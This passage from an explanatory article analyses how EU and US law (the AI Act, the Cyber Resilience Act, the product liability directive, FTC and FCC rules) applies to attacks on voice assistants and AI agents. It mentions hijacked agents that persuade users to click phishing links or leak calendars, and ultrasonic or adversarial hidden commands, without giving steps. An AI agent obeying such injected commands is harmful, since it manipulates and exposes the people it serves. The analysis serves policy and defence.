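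However, the ban applies only if the technique also distorts a person's behaviour, leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The woman took no decision about cat food, so on its ordinary meaning the ban does not apply. The ban also concerns AI systems that deploy the technique, and a finished recording on a video site is not obviously an AI system.

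The Act's ban comes closer to covering a hijacked agent that persuades its user to click on a phishing link, because the user then makes a harmful decision. But a lawyer would have to show that the attacker was "using" the user's agent within the meaning of the Act, which is arguable but not yet established.

At least one American broadcasting rule protects machines. The FCC forbids false emergency-alert signals, whose coded tones make other stations' equipment relay the alert. In 2015 the radio company iHeart agreed to pay $1 million after one of its shows played such tones and set off false alerts in several states. A similar rule for wake words would be easy to write, but a ban on every accidental "Alexa" would also prohibit much harmless television.

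### What manufacturers owe

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not make a company liable for designing a vulnerable product. In the United States, the pressure on manufacturers comes mainly from the Federal Trade Commission, which treats badly inadequate security as an unfair or deceptive practice. Calo and colleagues propose that the agency extend this to companies that ignore known ways of tricking their models, though this is not settled law. Khanna points to a precedent in the agency's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, which had failed to protect its customers against database attacks.

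Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", including adversarial examples. A perturbation in a song fits this description, but an ultrasonic command does not, because the recogniser transcribes it correctly. However, the article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use or output.

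Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain AI used in hiring or in medical devices. An ordinary kitchen speaker is not normally among them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for these duties as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028.

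The EU's Cyber Resilience Act matters more for homes. It lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" and smart door locks as important products, which face stricter checks than most other products. Manufacturers must protect them against unauthorised access, provide security updates and sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. These duties start on 11 December 2027 and do not cover speakers sold before then unless someone substantially modifies them. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in older products.

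Manufacturers and regulators may well disagree about whether the microphone flaw is "exploitable". Under the Act, a weakness is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. A manufacturer could point to devices that responded to ultrasound only at very short range, while a regulator could cite MetaAttack, which is portable and works from several metres away.

Victims can claim compensation under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker who exploited the defect.

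But the directive covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. If a hidden command turned off the heating in winter and an elderly man fell ill, he could have a claim. The woman could not recover her $60, because that is a purely financial loss. The directive also would not help someone whose calendar an agent had copied to a stranger, unless the leak caused a harm it covers.
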